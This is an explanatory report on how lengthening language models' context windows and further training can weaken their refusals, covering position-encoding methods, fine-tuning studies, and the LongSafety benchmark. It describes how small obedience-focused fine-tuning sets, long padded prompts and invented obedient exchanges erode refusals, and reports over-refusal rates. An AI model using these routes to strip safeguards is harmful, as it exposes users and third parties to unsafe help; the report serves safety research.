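# How training for longer context windows affects the safety of language models

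## How context windows are lengthened and how models learn to refuse

A language model's context window is the largest number of tokens it can take into account. Developers usually train a model on short texts first and lengthen the window later, a step called context extension, by changing how the model encodes each token's position and training it further on long documents. The model learns to refuse harmful requests mostly from short examples. Context extension can therefore harm safety in two ways. The extra training can weaken refusals that used to work, or the model can still refuse reliably on short prompts but fail to refuse on the longer prompts that now fit in the window.

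A token is a piece of text that the model handles as a unit, often a word or part of one. A window of 131,072 tokens ("128K" in product descriptions) can hold a novel of ordinary length. Windows have grown quickly. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) give a window of 2,000 tokens for GPT-3 and 2 million for Grok 4 Fast, a 2025 model.

### How a model keeps track of position

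Attention is the part of the model that lets each token draw on the tokens before it. For every token, the model computes a query vector and a key vector. The dot product of one token's query and another's key gives an attention score, which sets how much the second token contributes to the first. This product contains no information about the order of the tokens. Rotary position embeddings (RoPE), a very widely used method, add that information by splitting each query and key vector into pairs of numbers, treating each pair as a point on a plane, and rotating the point by an angle that grows with the token's position. For pair d of a token at position m, the angle is m·θ_d, where θ_d is a constant for that pair. When the query is at position m and the key is at position n, their positions affect the score only through the distance m − n.

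Each pair turns at its own speed. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, describe these speeds by wavelength, the number of tokens a pair needs for one full turn:

θ_d = b^(−2d/D)

λ_d = 2π/θ_d = 2π · b^(2d/D)

Here D is the number of dimensions in the vector and b is a constant, originally 10,000. With D = 128, as in the smallest of Meta's first LLaMA models, there are 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63. The fastest pair turns once every 6.3 tokens and the slowest every 54,410. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slow ones help to place a token within the whole document. The 14 slowest pairs never complete a turn during training on texts of 8,192 tokens, so longer texts produce angles that did not occur in training.

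*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) tested a LLaMA model with a 2,048-token window on longer texts. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, rose from about 7 to more than 1,000, which is no better than an untrained model. The model failed to answer a question at position 3,000 even though the evidence was nearby, at position 2,900. This happens because an attention score is a sum of waves, and a sum that stays small at every distance up to 2,048 can still become very large at greater distances. Further training on longer texts, with no other change, hardly helped, extending the usable window only from 2,048 to 2,560 tokens after more than 10,000 steps.

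### Position interpolation and YaRN

Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy called position interpolation, which compresses the new positions into the old range. If the old window has length L and the new one has length L′, the model divides each position m by the scale factor s = L′/L before computing its rotation. The result can be fractional, because a rotation is as well defined for position 6.5 as for position 6.

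Extending the context window from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, for example, means dividing each position by 16. A token at position 100,000 then gets the rotation previously used for position 6,250, which is well within the range the model was trained on. The drawback is that neighbouring tokens are now a sixteenth of a step apart instead of a full step.

This compression also affects short prompts. A request of 160 tokens used to occupy positions 0 to 159 and now fits between 0 and 10. Chen and colleagues therefore expected somewhat worse performance inside the original window, and they measured a rise in perplexity of 0.01 to 0.05 on a set of mathematical papers. The rise is small, but perplexity on mathematical papers is weak evidence about how compression affects refusals.

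YaRN (the name stands for "yet another RoPE extension method") treats the pairs differently according to their wavelength. It leaves a pair alone if the pair makes more than 32 full turns within the old window, and slows it by the whole factor s if it makes less than one. Pairs in between get a blend of the two treatments. (The limits of 32 and 1 are the values that Peng and colleagues found good for Llama models.) For the extension from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, with D = 128 and b = 10,000, the formulas leave 26 pairs untouched, blend 24 and slow 14 fully. One pair from each group shows the effect:

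| Pair | Original wavelength (tokens) | After position interpolation | After YaRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 101 | 6.3 |
| 38 | 1,490 | 23,840 | about 7,500 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 870,560 | 870,560 |

The fast pairs, which encode the order of nearby words, therefore behave as before. YaRN also multiplies the query and key vectors by 0.1·ln(s) + 1, which is about 1.28 when s is 16. This sharpens the attention scores, and Peng and colleagues found that it lowered perplexity across the whole extended window.

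The extension method affects how well a model performs on short inputs. After LLaMA 7B's context window was extended sixteenfold with 400 steps of training, its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 35.7 to 25.9 with position interpolation and to 30.0 with YaRN. Guessing would score 25. The newer Llama 2 7B, extended by the same factor with YaRN, lost just over one point. These scores measure knowledge, not safety, but they show that extending the context window can change how a model responds to prompts that would have fitted in the old one.

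Recent models apply YaRN to only some layers. Mellum 2, a code-oriented model whose window grew from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens, has some layers that attend to a short sliding stretch of text and others that attend to all of it. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), YaRN was applied only to the layers with full attention. On RULER, a set of synthetic long-input tasks, this method scored 0.64 at 64,000 tokens, compared with 0.52 for raising b in every layer and 0.33 for leaving RoPE unchanged. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model whose window grew fourfold to about a million tokens with YaRN on a quarter of its layers. The other layers had no RoPE to rescale. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) removed RoPE altogether during the extension because that did better at the longest lengths tested.

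### Why training on long documents usually follows

A new position encoding lets a model accept long inputs but doesn't make it good at handling them. In *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning*, Mehta, Yin and Durrett (2026) applied YaRN to Qwen2.5-7B only at inference, with no training, and its accuracy on a hard reasoning test with inputs of 16,000 to 128,000 tokens went from 20.7 to 21.2 per cent. Training had a larger effect when Chen and colleagues stretched a LLaMA model to 8,192 tokens. With interpolation alone, the model's perplexity was below 20, and 200 training steps brought it below the original model's 7.2. However, in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024) found that models extended with training generally work within the length they were extended to but still struggle beyond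 it.

Developers disagree widely about how much of this training a model needs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists budgets from under 20 billion tokens to 840 billion. Mellum 2 came within about a point of its final RULER scores after 30 billion tokens, and its developers continued to 117 billion mainly to let another part of the network settle. The size of the budget has some relevance to safety, because training on more tokens means more updates to weights that refusals may also depend on.

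### The stages of training

In pre-training, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. The text is cut into short sequences because the computation in attention grows with the square of the sequence length. To lengthen the context window, developers continue pre-training on long documents, with the same objective but longer sequences. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was pre-trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, and its long-document stage used 50 billion, less than one per cent of the total. Meta extended Llama 3's context window from 8,192 to 128,000 tokens in six steps, training on about 800 billion tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the engineers moved to the next length once the model had recovered its scores on short tests and could find a planted sentence anywhere in a text of the current length.

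Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it to reproduce chosen responses to prompts. Next, preference optimisation trains the model to favour better-rated responses over worse ones. A common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Some developers, including those of Mellum 2 and Olmo 3, add reinforcement learning at the end. The order of the stages can vary, and the developer of at least one model, GLM 4.5, lengthened the context window only after SFT.

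### Where refusals come from

Models learn to refuse mainly through SFT and preference optimisation. Filtering removes some harmful text before pre-training, but a model trained only to continue text does not reliably refuse. Developers therefore train it on safety data, which pairs risky prompts with safe responses. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that this blocks more than 95 per cent of unsafe prompts on some standard tests. Meta mixed such examples with ordinary helpful ones in the SFT of Llama 3, and used them again as preference pairs in DPO. It also added borderline prompts, which sound risky but should be answered, such as a question about how to steal the spotlight from a friend.

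Continued pre-training on long documents trains the model to predict the next token in text such as scientific papers and code repositories. Such text almost never contains refusals, so this training does not target refusal behavior.

Safety training examples are mostly short. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) write in *LongSafety* that the common public safety datasets are short. To their knowledge, their own dataset, whose examples average 40,900 tokens, was the first safety training set built for long inputs. General fine-tuning data is also mostly short. In the helpfulness part of Llama 3's SFT data, the average example had 846 tokens, and long examples made up 0.11 per cent of the total. Meta used only short data for DPO, having seen no harm to performance on long inputs. It did include some safety examples with long inputs to counter a known attack in which the user fills the prompt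 with invented exchanges where an assistant obeys harmful requests.

Short safety examples may not be enough to make a model safe on long inputs, because safety training does not automatically carry over to every kind of input. Meta found that what Llama 3 had learned about safety in English did not readily transfer to other languages. More direct evidence about length comes from Huang and colleagues, who found that combining short safety data with general long-input data improved long-input safety less than using long safety examples did.

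### Two rates that belong together

The violation rate is the share of risky prompts that receive an unsafe response, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refuses. Meta tuned Llama 3 to keep both low, because a model could reach a violation rate of zero by refusing every prompt, which would make it useless, or a false refusal rate of zero by answering every prompt.

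Real models drift towards the first extreme quite easily. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B for safety on examples whose responses were bare refusals. With 256 examples, the model complied with 3 per cent of the harmful prompts in one test set and failed to answer 52 per cent of a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous. With 2,048 examples, it complied with 1 per cent of the harmful prompts and failed to answer 84 per cent of the harmless ones. Judged by the violation rate alone, it had improved slightly. When the responses gave a reason instead of a bare refusal, the model answered roughly 70 per cent of the harmless prompts at every training set size from 256 to 1,024 examples.

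Refusals are harder to interpret when inputs are long, because a model that can no longer follow the input may also refuse. Hadeliya and colleagues gave models tasks that require software tools and padded the prompts with random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5 per cent of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40 per cent with 200,000 tokens of padding. Over the same range, its score on harmless tasks fell from 80 to 40 per cent. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered such refusals, and the drop on harmless tasks makes that plausible.

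### Safety erosion and the long-input safety gap

Safety erosion is the loss, after further training, of safe behaviour that the model showed before on the same prompts. The long-input safety gap is the difference between a model's safety on short prompts and its safety on long ones, whatever the cause. If V stands for the violation rate, then

erosion = V(model after training, prompts) − V(model before training, same prompts)

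gap = V(model, long prompts) − V(same model, short prompts)

Training that has nothing to do with context windows can also erode refusal. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports that three models complied with substantially more of the harmful requests in a standard test after further SFT on 20,000 mathematics problems with long worked reasoning. Training on the same problems and final solutions without the reasoning increased compliance much less, so the mathematics was not the main cause. The models trained on the reasoning tended to reason their way into complying with requests they would earlier have refused at once.

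Grok 4 Fast is an example of the gap. In the padding experiment, it refused about 80 per cent of harmful tasks when the prompt was short. At 200,000 tokens, it refused half as many according to the paper's results section, but only about 10 per cent according to the abstract. These figures compare short and long inputs to the same released model, so they do not show a loss of safety through training. The missing refusals did not lead to more harm in this case, because at that length the model could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Models that still function on long inputs can also show poor safety. The benchmark *LongSafety* (2025), which is unrelated to the training set of the same name by Huang and colleagues, has test cases averaging 5,424 words. Most of the 16 models tested responded safely in fewer than 55 per cent of cases, and a model's safety on short prompts did not reliably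 predict its safety on the benchmark.

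## What is known about long-document training and the loss of refusals

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of safety erosion, though one would be simple to run. Researchers could take a model that refuses harmful requests, extend its context window, and repeat the requests before any new safety training. Many long-window versions of Llama chat models exist, and someone may have run the test on one of them.

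The evidence that long-document training weakens refusals is mostly indirect. Experiments show that other kinds of harmless training weaken them, and context extension usually involves a lot of training. Published comparisons of short-window and long-window models show little difference in safety, but the safety training in those comparisons came, or may have come, after the extension.

### Comparisons that come close

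Microsoft released Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, in two versions, with context windows of about 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. The long version uses LongRoPE, another method of rescaling rotary embeddings. The *Phi-3 Technical Report* (Microsoft, 2024) gives safety scores for both. GPT-4 simulated the user in multi-turn conversations, then graded the model's responses for severity from 0 (no harm) to 7 (extreme harm).

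| Test | 4K version | 128K version |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property (severity 1 or more) | 23.95% | 21.50% |
| Continuing harmful text (severity 3 or more) | 0.75% | 1.08% |
| Summarising harmful text (severity 3 or more) | 10.00% | 10.20% |
| Jailbreaks (severity 1 or more) | 12.29% | 12.57% |
| Straying from the supplied text (0 to 4) | 0.603 | 0.637 |

The long-context version of Phi-3-mini did slightly worse than the short-context version on four tests and better on one. Microsoft published no error bars, but the percentages give a rough idea of the test sizes. The jailbreak rates of all six models in the comparison correspond to whole numbers of responses out of 700, which suggests a test of that size. If so, the two versions of Phi-3-mini differ by two responses. The rates for continuing harmful text fit a test of about 4,000 responses, with 30 failures for the short version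 and 43 for the long one, a gap that chance alone could produce.

The order of training is a bigger problem for this comparison than the missing error bars. Microsoft does not state at which stage it extended the window, and according to Replicate's *Model Summary*, a copy of the model card, the 128K version itself went through SFT and preference optimisation. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes how the company mixed safety data into both stages, had a separate team attack the resulting model, and trained it again on the weaknesses the team found. Several rounds of this reduced harmful responses to the team's prompts by 75 per cent on average. If the extension had weakened refusals, this work could have restored them. The scores show that a finished 128K model can be about as safe as the 4K version in ordinary conversations, but they do not show how the extension alone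 affected safety.

Llama 2 Long, a family of Meta models from 2023 with windows of up to 32,768 tokens, also leaves open whether extension harms refusals that are already in place. Meta extended the base model, which had not yet learned to refuse, and only afterwards trained it to chat. That later training reused the preference-training data of Llama 2 Chat and added questions and answers that Llama 2 Chat had written about long documents. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the resulting models "largely maintain the safety performance" of Llama 2, so safety training still works on a model with a longer window.

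ProLong's developers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests, and continued pre-training it on long documents until its context window reached 512,000 tokens. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) used the extended model as the starting point for their experiments in *When Long Helps Short*, but they measured capabilities and did not test refusals. Giving the original and extended models the same harmful prompts would supply most of the missing evidence on whether long-document training weakens refusals.

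The nearest thing to a before-and-after measurement comes from training on Chinese text. In *Examining Forgetting in Continual Pre-training of Aligned Large Language Models*, Li and Lee (2024) took Llama-2-7b-chat, which had already been through safety training, and continued pre-training it on 1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese using next-token prediction, the same objective as in context extension. Toxic output hardly changed on English prompts, going from 0.03 to 0.05 per cent, but rose from 0.22 to 5.74 per cent on Chinese prompts. The base model, Llama 2 without chat training, scored 24.80 per cent on the Chinese prompts, so the additional training closed nearly a quarter of the gap between the chat model and the base model. It closed most of the gap on an English test of truthfulness, where the chat model's score fell from 44.6 to 40.2 and the base model scored 39.0.

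Much of the rise in toxicity probably came from the model's switch from English to Chinese. The original chat model answered 99 per cent of Chinese prompts in English. After the extra training, it answered 84 per cent of them in Chinese, a language in which it had presumably seen little safety data. Li and Lee noticed that the variants that wrote more Chinese also tended to be more toxic, so toxicity rose most where training had changed the model's behaviour most. Training on long documents might similarly leave responses to short prompts almost as safe as before, but make the model much less predictable on the long inputs it can now accept.

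This is still only an analogy, because Li and Lee measured toxicity and truthfulness, not refusals, and did not choose their documents for length. They also used far less training than many context extensions do. Xiong and colleagues, for example, trained on 400 billion tokens at a similar learning rate.

### Harmless fine-tuning can erode refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that a little fine-tuning can undo a lot of safety training. In one experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten hand-written examples that presented the model as an "absolutely obedient agent" but were not explicitly toxic. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), which reproduced the training, reports that the models would then carry out nearly any harmful instruction. For comparison, the same paper puts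 the safety data of current models at more than 100,000 examples.

Those ten examples trained the model to obey, so they are a poor guide to the effect of training on scientific papers and code. Mathematics problems are a more neutral test. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, on 2,000 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with worked solutions. They made one pass through the data using LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them.

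Heimann and Jacob tested the model on 420 harmful prompts and 350 harmless ones. The harmful set combined 200 prompts from XSTest, 120 from AdvBench and 100 from JailbreakBench, all public safety tests. The harmless set had 250 XSTest prompts that are safe but resemble dangerous requests, and 100 prompts from JailbreakBench. They used another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to judge whether each response was a refusal, because searching for stock phrases misses some refusals by fine-tuned models. They repeated the training five times, each time with a fresh sample of problems and new random starting values.

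| | Before | After ordinary SFT | After SFT with reweighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 95.5% | 81.0% | 85.7% |
| Harmless prompts refused | 19.8% | 7.3% | 10.2% |
| Maths problems solved | 58.2% | 68.4% | 67.4% |

After ordinary SFT, the model refused about 60 fewer of the 420 harmful prompts, a drop of 14.5 percentage points. This is far larger than the variation between the five runs, which had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. The violation rate may have risen by less, since a response can be harmless without being a refusal.

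The false refusal rate also fell, by 12.5 points. The model's odds of refusing a harmful prompt fell by a factor of about five, and its odds of refusing a harmless one by a factor of about three. Most of the change therefore looks like a general decline in refusing, with a smaller loss in the model's ability to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Heimann and Jacob measure that ability by subtracting the harmless refusal rate from the harmful one, and the difference fell only from 75.7 to 73.7 points. A developer might welcome part of this change, because the original model refused a fifth of the harmless prompts.

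Training does not always erode refusals in this way. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still refused 97.8 per cent of harmful prompts after training on the same mathematics problems, but only 49.6 per cent when the same training method was used with Alpaca, a set of general instructions and answers. The effect depends on both the model and the data, and neither result predicts what training on books and code repositories would do.

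Even so, the training set of 2,000 word problems with solutions contains well under a million tokens, while context extension often uses tens of billions. However, SFT trains the model directly on how to respond to a user, which training on long documents mostly does not do.

A much larger model shows a similar loss. *SafeChain* (2025) compared Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with R1-70B, the same model after fine-tuning on long chains of reasoning, and found R1-70B less safe. Only 32.3 per cent of R1-70B's responses were safe, but the comparison used 350 pairs selected with the help of a safety evaluator's flags, so the figure is not a safety rate for ordinary prompts. Another limitation is that the training texts were long because of their responses, whereas context extension is about long inputs.

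### Forgetting through weight change

Continued pre-training adjusts the same weights as safety training, moving them in whatever direction improves prediction of the new documents. If those documents contain no refusals, the objective does not penalise changes that happen to make refusals less likely, so a model can lose the behaviour simply because its training no longer includes examples of it.

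Li and Lee's results fit this account. When they used LoRA at the learning rate of their main experiment, toxicity on Chinese prompts was only 0.79 per cent. At ten times that rate it was 7.97 per cent, higher than with ordinary training of all the weights. The comparison is complicated because the model also learned less at the lower rate, answering 29 per cent of Chinese prompts in Chinese, compared with 91 per cent at the higher rate. Freezing parts of the network made less difference. Toxicity was 7.12 per cent with the first ten layers frozen and 4.69 per cent with the last ten frozen, so the loss does not seem to come from one end of the network alone.

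The loss of refusals also depends on which tokens the training emphasises. Ordinary SFT weights every token in a response equally, and in GSM8K the final answers make up only about 5 per cent of these tokens. Heimann and Jacob tried giving the final answers as much total weight as all the reasoning before them. As the last column of the table shows, this preserved about a third of the refusals that ordinary SFT had lost and barely reduced accuracy. It preserved more refusals than ordinary SFT in all five runs. Both methods used the same examples, so the number of examples or tokens is not enough to predict how many refusals will be lost.

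Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct shows the same pattern, with refusals falling by very different amounts after training on mathematics and on Alpaca. Long-document training could plausibly erode refusals somewhat through forgetting, but no published result shows how much refusal rates fall for a given number of long-document tokens.

### Dependence on the first tokens of a response

A model writes its response one token at a time, and each token depends on those already written. A response that begins with an apology usually continues as a refusal. One that begins with the first step of a solution usually continues as an answer. The probability of refusing a prompt x can therefore be written as a sum over possible openings o:

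P(refusal | x) = Σ P(o | x) · P(refusal | x, o)

If a model almost always refuses after an apologetic opening and almost never refuses after any other, whether it refuses depends almost entirely on how it begins. If training then lowers the share of responses to harmful requests that open with an apology from 95 to 80 per cent, refusals will fall by about 15 percentage points, even if the model's internal representation of those requests is unchanged.

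This would explain how ten examples can override so much safety training, since they would only have to change how the model begins its response, not erase what it learned about harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), summarising earlier work, says that safety-related information may remain represented in a model even when it generates harmful responses. The Qwen result is also compatible with this explanation. GSM8K solutions begin with the first step of the reasoning, and a model trained on such openings might begin fewer responses with an apology, which would reduce refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. However, Heimann and Jacob did not examine the opening tokens, so this reading of their result is a guess.

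If the first tokens of a response matter most, the long-input SFT that follows context extension poses a greater risk to refusals than the extension itself. Continued pre-training on books and code repositories does not directly train how the model begins a response, because these documents contain no user's turn followed by an assistant's response. SFT on long examples does, because every example has a response and nearly all of these responses are answers rather than refusals. Measuring refusals after each stage would test this.

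### Altered position signals

Rescaling the position encoding also affects short prompts, so it could weaken refusals that rely on attention patterns learned with the original rotation angles, even before any further training. The drops in MMLU scores after position interpolation and YaRN make this a reasonable concern.

Longer training seems to repair the damage to knowledge. The MMLU losses appeared after only 400 training steps, whereas Xiong and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps after raising the constant b to slow the rotations. Their models did better than the originals on short tests. The MMLU score rose from 45.3 to 47.8 for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 68.9 to 71.7 for the 70-billion-parameter model. They attribute the gains to the extra computation and what the models learned from the new long texts.

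Refusals might not recover in the same way. Long documents are full of facts and grammar, so training on them reinforces both while the model adapts to the new angles, but it does not reinforce refusing. If the new encoding disrupted refusals, they could stay disrupted until the next round of safety training. This is conjecture, and no published experiment seems to have isolated the effect. Researchers could do so with little compute by rescaling the positions of a chat model, without further training, and counting its refusals.

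The new encoding could also make a model safer on long inputs by helping it attend to a safety instruction at the top of the prompt. Xiong and colleagues found that with the original Llama 2 encoding, the model could not make effective use of text more than 4,000 to 6,000 tokens away, even after extensive training on long documents. Slower rotations removed this limit.

### Greater reliance on the supplied text

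A model can answer a question from knowledge stored in its weights or from the text in its prompt. Zheng and colleagues found that the choice of SFT data changes how much a model relies on each. They trained copies of the extended ProLong model on different datasets, using 1 billion tokens for each. The datasets included UltraChat, a collection of conversations averaging 568 tokens, and ChatQA2, whose examples average 9,548 tokens. The researchers then gave each model a false statement followed by a question about it. One prompt stated that the Chinese city of Shijiazhuang was a new city in the USA and asked whether it was in China. A model scored a point if it ignored the false statement.

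| Topic | Accuracy after short SFT | Accuracy after long SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Geography | 99.8% | 50% |
| Sport | 77% | 48% |
| Celebrities | 65% | 44% |
| Technology | 59% | 34% |

The model trained on long examples was much more easily misled. Models trained on mixtures of the two datasets mostly fell in between. Zheng and colleagues also found signs of the change in the attention heads that copy relevant text from the prompt. Of these heads, 35 copied better in the model trained on ChatQA2 and 11 copied better in the other model.

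The length of the training examples may not fully explain the gap between the two models. ChatQA2 was designed to improve work with long inputs and retrieved documents, so training on it rewards a model for trusting what the prompt contains, whereas UltraChat is general conversation. Training on short passages with questions about them might produce the same preference, but Zheng and colleagues did not test that. Both models had already been through context extension, so the gap is an effect of supervised fine-tuning.

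The connection to safety is also an inference. A model that gives more weight to the prompt and less to its training may be easier to persuade to comply, for example with a forged authorisation or the invented exchanges with an obedient assistant that Meta trained Llama 3 to resist. It could also follow a developer's safety instructions more closely, since these are part of the prompt too. The experiment used false statements about cities and celebrities, so it does not show which effect would be larger. Still, greater reliance on the prompt is the only one of the possible mechanisms that researchers have linked to long training examples by measurement.

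### Evidence that long training can help

Training on long examples does not seem to make models generally worse at short tasks. Zheng and colleagues tested their models on nine short benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Models trained on the three long datasets averaged between 57.8 and 58.3, while those trained on the two short datasets averaged 53.4 (UltraChat) and 57.5 (Tulu-v2). The advantage over Tulu-v2 is slight, so the quality of the data may matter as much as its length.

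Swapping parts of the models supported the result. When Zheng and colleagues put the attention weights of the ChatQA2 model, which was trained on long examples, into the UltraChat model, the UltraChat model's score on GSM8K rose from 54.7 to 67.8 per cent. The reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 model's score from 68.8 to 65.2 per cent. They also swapped the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store much of a model's factual knowledge. On a test about capital cities, this raised the UltraChat model's score by about two points and lowered the ChatQA2 model's by about the same amount.

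Papers disagree about how continued pre-training on long documents affects performance on short tasks. Zheng and colleagues treat it as settled that performance falls unless developers mix in short texts, but Xiong and colleagues saw short-task scores improve.

There is less evidence on safety training itself. Huang and colleagues report in *LongSafety* that training on their long safety examples made models safer on both short and long prompts. *Don't Walk the Line* (2025) found that adding 1,970 longer prompts to the safety training of Qwen2.5-7B made that training slightly less effective. It lowered the model's harmfulness score from 0.16 to 0.05 with the longer prompts and to 0.03 without them. However, these prompts had at most 1,000 words, which fits easily in any modern context window.

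Good capability scores are weak evidence that a model still refuses harmful requests. Li and Lee's model became less truthful and more toxic while its MMLU score rose from 46.6 to 49.1. Heimann and Jacob's model gained ten points in mathematics but lost more than fourteen points in refusals. The capability checks Meta used to decide when to lengthen Llama 3's context window further would not have detected either problem on their own.

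## Measuring safety before and after the window is lengthened

A test for safety erosion compares versions of a model from before and after context extension. Both versions get the same risky prompts, once on their own and once with a long document attached, and the same judge labels all the responses. This gives four violation rates. The invented rates below are for a model whose window grew from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens.

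| Violation rate (invented) | Short prompts (about 200 tokens) | Long prompts (about 7,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 4% | 10% |
| Extended model | 5% | 30% |

Safety erosion is the difference between the rows, which is 1 point on short prompts and 20 points on long ones. The long-input safety gap is the difference between the columns. It is 6 points for the old model and 25 for the extended model, so the extension added 19 points. Tests with only short prompts would show almost no change, and a team that tested only the extended model would attribute all 25 points to the extension.

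Suppose instead that the extended model had violation rates of 18 per cent on short prompts and 24 per cent on long ones. Erosion would then be 14 points at both lengths, but the gap would still be 6 points, so a team that measured only the gap would miss the erosion. The fix would probably differ too. Repeating the original safety training might restore the refusals this model has lost, whereas the model in the table mainly needs to learn to refuse harmful requests in long prompts.

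### Where the comparison runs out

The long prompts in this example stop at 7,000 tokens because the old model cannot handle more than 8,192. Beyond that limit it produces nonsense, which a judge looking for harmful content would probably rate as safe. Testers can therefore measure the gap at 100,000 tokens, but not the erosion.

Testers can partly work around this. Testing at many lengths would show whether the violation rate climbs steadily from inside the old window or jumps just beyond it, and a jump would suggest that the extension was the cause. Testers could also rescale the old model's positions so that it accepts long prompts without further training. Such a model handles long inputs badly, though, so they would need to compare its refusals with its responses to harmless tasks. It may be more practical to extend the same model twice with different training data and compare the two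 versions at 100,000 tokens. This would show which version lost less safety, but not how much either had lost.

Which "old model" to compare against depends on when the developer extends the window. If the extension comes before any safety training, the model has not yet learned to refuse, so the right comparison is a copy of the same model that kept the short window and went through the same safety training. If the extension comes later, the developer can save a copy after each stage (the new position encoding, the long documents, SFT, preference optimisation) and test every copy to find out which stage made the model less safe.

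Small sets of prompts cannot detect small declines in safety. At a violation rate of 10 per cent, the measured difference between two models has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points with 200 prompts and about 2 points with 1,500, at 95 per cent confidence. Running the same prompts on both models usually narrows these margins, because only the prompts on which the models differ affect the measured difference.

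### The Tsinghua benchmark

The main published benchmarks cover at most the bottom row of the table. They test released models on long inputs, sometimes with short inputs for comparison. *LongSafety*, a benchmark from researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, uses real documents. Its 46 annotators searched the web for English texts of more than 3,000 words on subjects such as fraud, self-harm and copyright. For each text, they wrote three instructions that might draw out an unsafe response, without jailbreak templates, and the researchers kept the most promising one. The benchmark has 1,543 cases, which average 5,424 words and cover seven kinds of safety issue and six kinds of task, such as answering questions and role-play.

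The cases vary widely in severity. One pairs a study of the cocaine trade's finances with a request for ways to take part in the trade. Another pairs an article about the ethics of lying with an instruction to rewrite it to say that lying is always ethical if the liar means well. Some developers would accept a model complying with the second request, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model gives dangerous help.

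The judge consists of three copies of GPT-4o mini. One lists safe and unsafe ways of responding to the instruction, one summarises the document in relation to the instruction, and one uses both texts to label the response. The summary matters when a response is harmless only in the context of the document, for example when it repeats an attack method from the text to explain a defence. On 500 responses, half safe and half unsafe, the judge matched the human labels 92 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-4o mini alone. The human annotators had agreed on about 82 per cent of the labels before the researchers reviewed the disagreements.

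All 16 models did worse with the document than without it. Here are six of them:

| Model | Safe without the document | Safe with the document, at both positions | Rate per position if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 76.8% | 88% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 89.9% | 77.7% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 73.7% | 40.4% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.6% | 19.1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 13.4% | 37% |
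| Mixtral-8x7B | 44.7% | 20.1% | 45% |

Llama-3.1-8B's score dropped the most from the short test to the long test, by 60.8 points, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's dropped the least, by 12.2. However, scores on the two tests are not directly comparable. The short test requires one safe response per case, while the long test requires two, one with the instruction before the document and one with it after. A model would therefore tend to score lower on the long test even if the document did not affect its responses.

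The last column of the table gives a rough correction. If the two responses were independent and equally likely to be safe, the rate at each position would be the square root of the published score. For Llama-3.1-8B, that is √0.134, or about 37 per cent. On this assumption, Claude 3.5 Haiku's gap shrinks from 12 points to 2, and Mixtral's disappears.

Assuming independence probably overcorrects, because an instruction that succeeds at one position is likely to succeed at the other. If the two responses always agreed, the rate per position would equal the published score. Llama-3.1-8B's true rate is therefore likely to lie between 13 and 37 per cent, which leaves a gap of 37 to 61 points. Even if the model never failed at both positions in the same case, its average rate would be 57 per cent, still well below 74.2, so no assumption about the two positions can remove the gap. The benchmark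 is thus good evidence that some models have a large long-input safety gap, but weak evidence about models whose two scores are close.

Anyone reusing the benchmark should report results separately for each instruction position, because position can affect whether a model responds safely. The Tsinghua researchers describe cases in which Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-70B complied with a harmful instruction placed before the document but responded safely when it came after. They suggest that a model attends too little to the harmfulness of an instruction thousands of tokens back. The cases were hand-picked, so they do not show how often position changes the response.

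The benchmark has no harmless instructions, so it cannot measure false refusals. Its scores also depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. A safety reminder raised Llama-3.1-8B's long-context score from 13.4 to 60.2 per cent, and a stronger one raised it to 84.4. A developer who revised the system prompt while extending the window could easily confuse the effects of the two changes.

### Does the length matter, or the subject?

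A document can make a model less safe either because it is long or because it is about something harmful. The Tsinghua researchers ran two more experiments to separate these causes, using two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models.

One experiment tested 400 instructions, each paired in turn with its original document, a document about a different safety issue, and random words. The three texts were the same length for a given instruction. All four models were least safe with the original document and about equally safe with the other two texts, so a document's subject affects safety even when its length is held constant. The effect was larger for the GPT-4o models than for the Llama models, whose safety changed relatively little across the three texts.

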